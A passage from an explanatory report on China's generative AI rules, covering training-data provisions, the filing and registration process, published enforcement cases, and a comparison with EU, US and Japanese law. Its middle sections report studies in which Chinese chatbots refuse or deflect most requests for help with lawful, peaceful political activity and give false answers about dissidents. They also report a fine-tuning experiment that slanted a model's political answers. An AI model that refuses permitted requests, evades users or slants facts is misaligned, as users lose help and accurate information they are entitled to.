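
Article 6 promotes public platforms for training data and the orderly opening of government data by type and grade. It also encourages the use of "safe and reliable" data resources, but does not require anyone to train on them.

Using officially approved text would make the source checks easier for a provider to pass, and might also change the model's answers about politics. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on state-scripted material. After 64,000 examples, its answers described China as democratic, while the baseline model's answers described it as an autocracy. The material was not an Article 6 dataset, but the result suggests that a dataset can pass every safety check and still slant a model's answers.

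### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, in most cases 100 times each. They asked in both Chinese and English, except for Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese. The questions concerned human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that the government had censored on social media. They wrote the questions in June 2023, before the final Measures appeared.

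In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models refused 0% to 2.8%. Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers to 8% to 22% of the questions, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary hallucinations about people who rarely appeared in the training data, which is a likely result of filtering.

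The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2025. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Its 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity differed only in the place, the aim and the attitude to the government. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Four American models refused 22.9%, 0% and 0.3% respectively.

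Models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. But the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. This seems inconsistent with the standard, which allows refusals only for obviously extreme questions and those that obviously invite prohibited content. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because the penalty for a forbidden answer is worse than the consequences of an unnecessary refusal.

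In Chinese, 23% of the same models' political answers deflected the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Some sent the user to official channels, for example. A deflection like this could pass both kinds of output test, because it contains nothing prohibited and may not count as a refusal. The 5% limit on refusals may therefore encourage evasive answers, although nobody has shown that it does.

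### Training data, tuning or filters?

A refusal can come from the text a model learned from, from later tuning or from a filter on the hosted service, and neither study can separate these causes. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences on 30 less sensitive questions, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between languages. Both findings suggest that training data is not the whole explanation, but Pan and Xu warn that this does not prove regulation caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues isolate the effect of naming China but not the cause of that effect, and they count blocks by a platform's filter as refusals.

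Smaller pieces of evidence point to each layer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through its API on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese. For some prompts, the service returned only the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 scored zero out of ten on Taiwan's sovereignty in both languages, and its written reasoning repeated the official position that Taiwan has always belonged to China. A filter can't explain this result. Ten questions are very few, but the reasoning suggests that training or tuning had shaped the model itself.

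The experiment in Fortune is the only one of these that isolates the effect of training data, because the researchers controlled what the model learned. They could not retrain commercial American models, so they compared those models' answers in two languages. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. Claude's American developer had no duty to uphold core socialist values, so Chinese training text is the more likely cause.

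### Are the content duties justified?

The government argues in Articles 1 and 3 that AI can develop healthily only if the state also protects national security, the public interest and people's rights. The introduction to the 2025 standard adds that new risks make a safety baseline urgent. Many of the 31 risks, including discrimination, defamation and leaks of personal information, would worry regulators anywhere. There is also a reasonable argument for holding providers responsible for text their models write, and fixed pass marks help companies plan.

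The numerical limits are more precise than the categories of content they apply to. Two assessors using the same 5% limit could disagree about whether an article on local corruption harms the nation's image. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) said the May 2024 draft of the standard focused primarily on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

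Pan and Xu worry most about users who know little about politics and ask a chatbot for basic facts, because they may not notice when an answer leaves something out. Harmless subjects can be affected too. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks bear an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues point to a harm that the government itself might care about. Rulers learn about grievances and failed policies from public criticism, so officials are less well informed when a model won't help people write it.

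## How are the Measures enforced, and how do they compare with rules abroad?

Most enforcement of the Measures happens before a service opens to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation". In practice, the provider must satisfy both a provincial office and the CAC before launching. The penalties published so far mostly concern companies that skipped this step or did not label AI content.

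### Who has to file

The Measures do not define the phrase in Article 17. It comes from CAC rules of 2018, which apply it to forums, chat rooms, livestreams and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to act. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not fit this description neatly, but regulators have read the phrase broadly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including image generators and APIs open to users.

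In the filing guide *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, 崔, 范, 魏 and colleagues (2026) warn companies that a beta test also falls under the rules if its users are unspecified members of the public. It is still unclear whether the rules cover services sold only to businesses. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, reports anecdotes of regulators applying the rules to some enterprise products.

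### From application to filing number

Suppose a company in Guangdong has fine-tuned an open model and wants to release it as a chatbot. 崔 and colleagues estimate five months of preparation: one for the data, two for training and two for adjustments. The company contacts the provincial CAC office, sits a preliminary test there and receives the forms. It then prepares six main documents:

- the application form
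- the security assessment report
- the user agreement
- the rules for labelling data
- the list of blocked keywords
- the test questions

The company states the sources and scale of its training data on the form. The report covers open-source, self-collected and purchased data separately and includes an assessment of whether the company obtained the data lawfully. This gives officials their first evidence of whether the company has met its duties under Article 7. The company also reports its results on the tests in the basic security standard.

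Guangdong asks for twenty test accounts, ten with the safety checks on and ten with no filter, so officials can see what the model generates by itself. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the service, then sends the application to the CAC in Beijing. The CAC brings in experts, consults other authorities (including those for industry and public security), and tests the service again. If the application fails, the company corrects its papers or adjusts its model, then reapplies.

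A successful applicant receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list. The service must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days.

### Three procedures with similar names

The filing described above and an older algorithm filing have the same Chinese name, 备案. Registration (登记) is a third procedure. The table draws on the Guangzhou government's guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, Bit Wise, and 崔 and colleagues.

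| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Recommendation, synthesis and other algorithms | Public services on a company's own or modified model | Public applications that call a filed model unchanged |
| Submitted to | The CAC's national online system | Provincial office, then the CAC | Provincial office |
| Assessment | Algorithm self-assessment | Full security assessment report | No security assessment report |
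| Official testing | Largely a formality | Often several rounds | Provincial test |

A company that connects its app to a filed model through an API therefore has to register, but if it fine-tunes the model first, it has to file. Many companies also need an algorithm filing, which is why the totals for the two filing systems differ so much. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms in the older algorithm filing system in November 2025, while the CAC had accepted only 611 generative AI filings by the start of that month.

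Article 17 mentions only the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, which let a company file up to ten working days after it starts the service. The heavier procedure, which involves meetings and tests before launch, grew out of official practice, and Pi and colleagues note that it has no explicit legal basis. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

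### A filing or a licence?

Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to registration or licensing. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Zhang, who wrote that many firms merely had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, with Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. They described repeated rounds of testing and fine-tuning, and one said that a company can't really "fail" because it adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a long time.

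App stores add to the pressure. Pi and colleagues report that some now ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new app. A leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023. This often-cited case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the removal came two weeks before the Measures took effect and the store's notice cited the deep synthesis provisions and permits from the industry ministry (quoted by Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵, 2023, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

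The filing requirement is in effect a licence, but not in legal form, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a departmental rule such as the Measures create one. For licences, that law normally requires an authority to decide within a fixed period and give written reasons for a refusal. The Measures set no such timetable for a company waiting for its filing number.

Some companies have a financial reason to file anyway, because their local governments reward successful filings. Haizhu district in Guangzhou proposed up to 1 million yuan for a first filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers each company up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations.

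### What the CAC's counts can and can't show

By 30 June 2026 the CAC had accepted 988 filings, and local offices had completed 598 registrations, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 1,112 filings and 731 registrations for the end of August. By 31 October the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC. Registrations grew by about 60% in the four months from the end of June, and filings by 26%. Much of the growth therefore came from applications built on models that someone else had already filed.

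The list now includes products from foreign companies. The first came from Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, and all were assistants or customer service tools. The latest batch also included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

These figures count only approvals, so they cannot be used to calculate a pass rate. The CAC does not publish refusals, withdrawn applications or waiting times. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had been filed, but Bit Wise notes that 60 of the 305 were built by research institutions that may never have wanted to release them. The totals also don't show how often officials found a defect in training data, or whether a company fixed one before it reapplied.

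Officials may not have checked every claim, either. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications. A filing number shows that a service got through the process, but it is much weaker evidence that every dataset used to train the model was lawful.

### Powers after launch

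Article 19 requires a provider to explain its training data to inspectors and give them technical and data support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, so Article 19 does not help a novelist find out whether a company trained on her book. She would have to sue and rely on the Supreme People's Court's rules of proof.

A foreign company may have no staff or assets in China to penalise, so blocking its service under Article 20 is the practical remedy.

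Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in other statutes. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. It also has a new article on AI, which supports the development of training data resources and calls for stronger safety supervision. Where no statute sets a penalty, regulators can impose only the milder sanctions in the Measures, up to suspension of the service.

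### Published penalties and campaigns

Several cases from 2025 concern missing assessments or filings. During a national campaign against the misuse of AI, Jiangsu's regulator found 50 websites and 42 apps with no filing or registration and gave them a deadline to file. In September the CAC publicised the case of a Zhejiang company that had launched a face-swapping app without a security assessment. App stores removed the app. Shanghai's regulator opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored their generative AI features after being ordered to take them down. 崔 and colleagues describe these cases as the Shanghai office's first use of the Measures.

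The 2026 cases were more varied:

- **12 February:** The CAC concluded investigations into platforms carrying unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).
- **March:** The regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out a safety evaluation, as MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026) reports.
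- **Late April:** Regulators questioned and warned three services over labelling and ordered corrections, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) names them as CapCut, Cat Box and Jimeng AI and lists the Measures among the rules they broke.
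- **6 July:** The CAC announced the first results of an investigation into AI platforms, apps, agents and model providers that it had begun in April. Digital Policy Alert names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek and classes the case as content moderation.

China enforces copyright separately from the Measures. In June 2026 the National Copyright Administration and three other bodies launched "Sword Net 2026", the latest of their campaigns against online piracy, with AI as a priority. The campaign's targets include people who use AI tools to rewrite or alter other people's work, according to 金融界's *我的文字不是AI的免费午餐！”Anthropic豪掷15亿美元“赎罪”，给全球数据“白嫖”敲响警钟* (2026).

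None of the published penalties above is known to rest on Article 7.

### The same questions abroad

The European Union, the United States and Japan regulate training data mostly through copyright and privacy law. The EU has added duties for developers of general-purpose models.

| | China | EU | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of services to the mainland public | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Anyone who copies works; no comprehensive federal AI law | Anyone who uses works; the AI law sets no penalties for companies |
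| Checks before release | Assessment, official testing and filing | Documentation, but no general approval | No general federal approval | No general approval |
| Copyright in training | No express exception; courts unsettled | Allowed with lawful access unless owners opt out | Fair use, case by case | Broad exception with limits |
| Personal data | Mainly consent or information already public | "Legitimate interests" can be enough | No general federal privacy law; state rules vary | Stated purpose; stricter rules for sensitive data |
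| Disclosure of training data | To regulators | Public summary | No general federal duty; California requires a summary | No general duty |
| Political content | Must uphold core socialist values | No equivalent | No equivalent for public services | No equivalent |

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of web domains by volume, with a shorter list for small firms. An author can therefore check whether a large website was a source, but usually not whether the developer used her book. *An Evaluation Framework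 for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Tarun Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2026 amendment changed the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems, but those duties are separate from Article 53.

EU copyright law allows text and data mining of works that the developer can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. The "legitimate interests" ground in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives developers more flexibility to process personal data than PIPL does, but they must be able to show that the processing is necessary and that the interests and rights of the people whose data they use do not outweigh their own interests.

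American courts decide the copyright question under fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was scanning books it had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled with the authors for 1.5 billion dollars, and 金融界 reported the court's final approval in July 2026. The settlement set no precedent on whether training is fair use in general.

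In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, a trial judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence in February 2025. Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a search tool, and the judge rejected the defence partly because the two products competed. Ross appealed, so the trial ruling alone isn't a safe guide to current law. The case also did not involve generative AI.

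Japan gives developers the clearest permission. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows the use of a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the work expresses. This includes commercial training, but the use must be necessary and must not unreasonably harm the owner. Under 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception does not cover training meant to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

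The four systems treat training on pirated novels differently. A Chinese provider would struggle to call the novels a lawful source on any reading of Article 7. A European developer would lack the lawful access that the mining exception requires. In the United States, Judge Alsup's ruling excused the training but not the pirated library. Japan's Article 30-4 does not expressly require a lawful source, although the Japanese guidance warns developers against knowingly collecting from pirate sites.

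### Are China's rules the strictest?

Of these four systems, China's has the most demanding pre-release requirements and content rules. It is the only one that requires an ordinary chatbot to pass official tests before the public can use it. The nearest American counterpart to its content rules is a 2025 executive order on "ideological neutrality", which covers only the models federal agencies buy.

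The claim is much weaker for training data. A Chinese provider explains its sources to officials, who must keep the details confidential. Pi and colleagues found that the public gets only basic facts, such as the algorithm's name and purpose. Developers in Europe have to publish their sources. Chinese coverage sometimes makes Article 7 sound stricter than it is. Article 7 does not require a complete provenance ledger, although 金融界 wrote that it does. The detailed record-keeping comes from the recommended standards.

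The Anthropic settlement and the two Chinese Ultraman judgments awarded fairly close amounts per work. The settlement covered nearly half a million books at roughly 3,000 dollars each, while the judgments awarded 10,000 and 30,000 yuan, or about 1,400 and 4,200 dollars, for a single character. The American total was much larger because a class action combined the claims of many authors.
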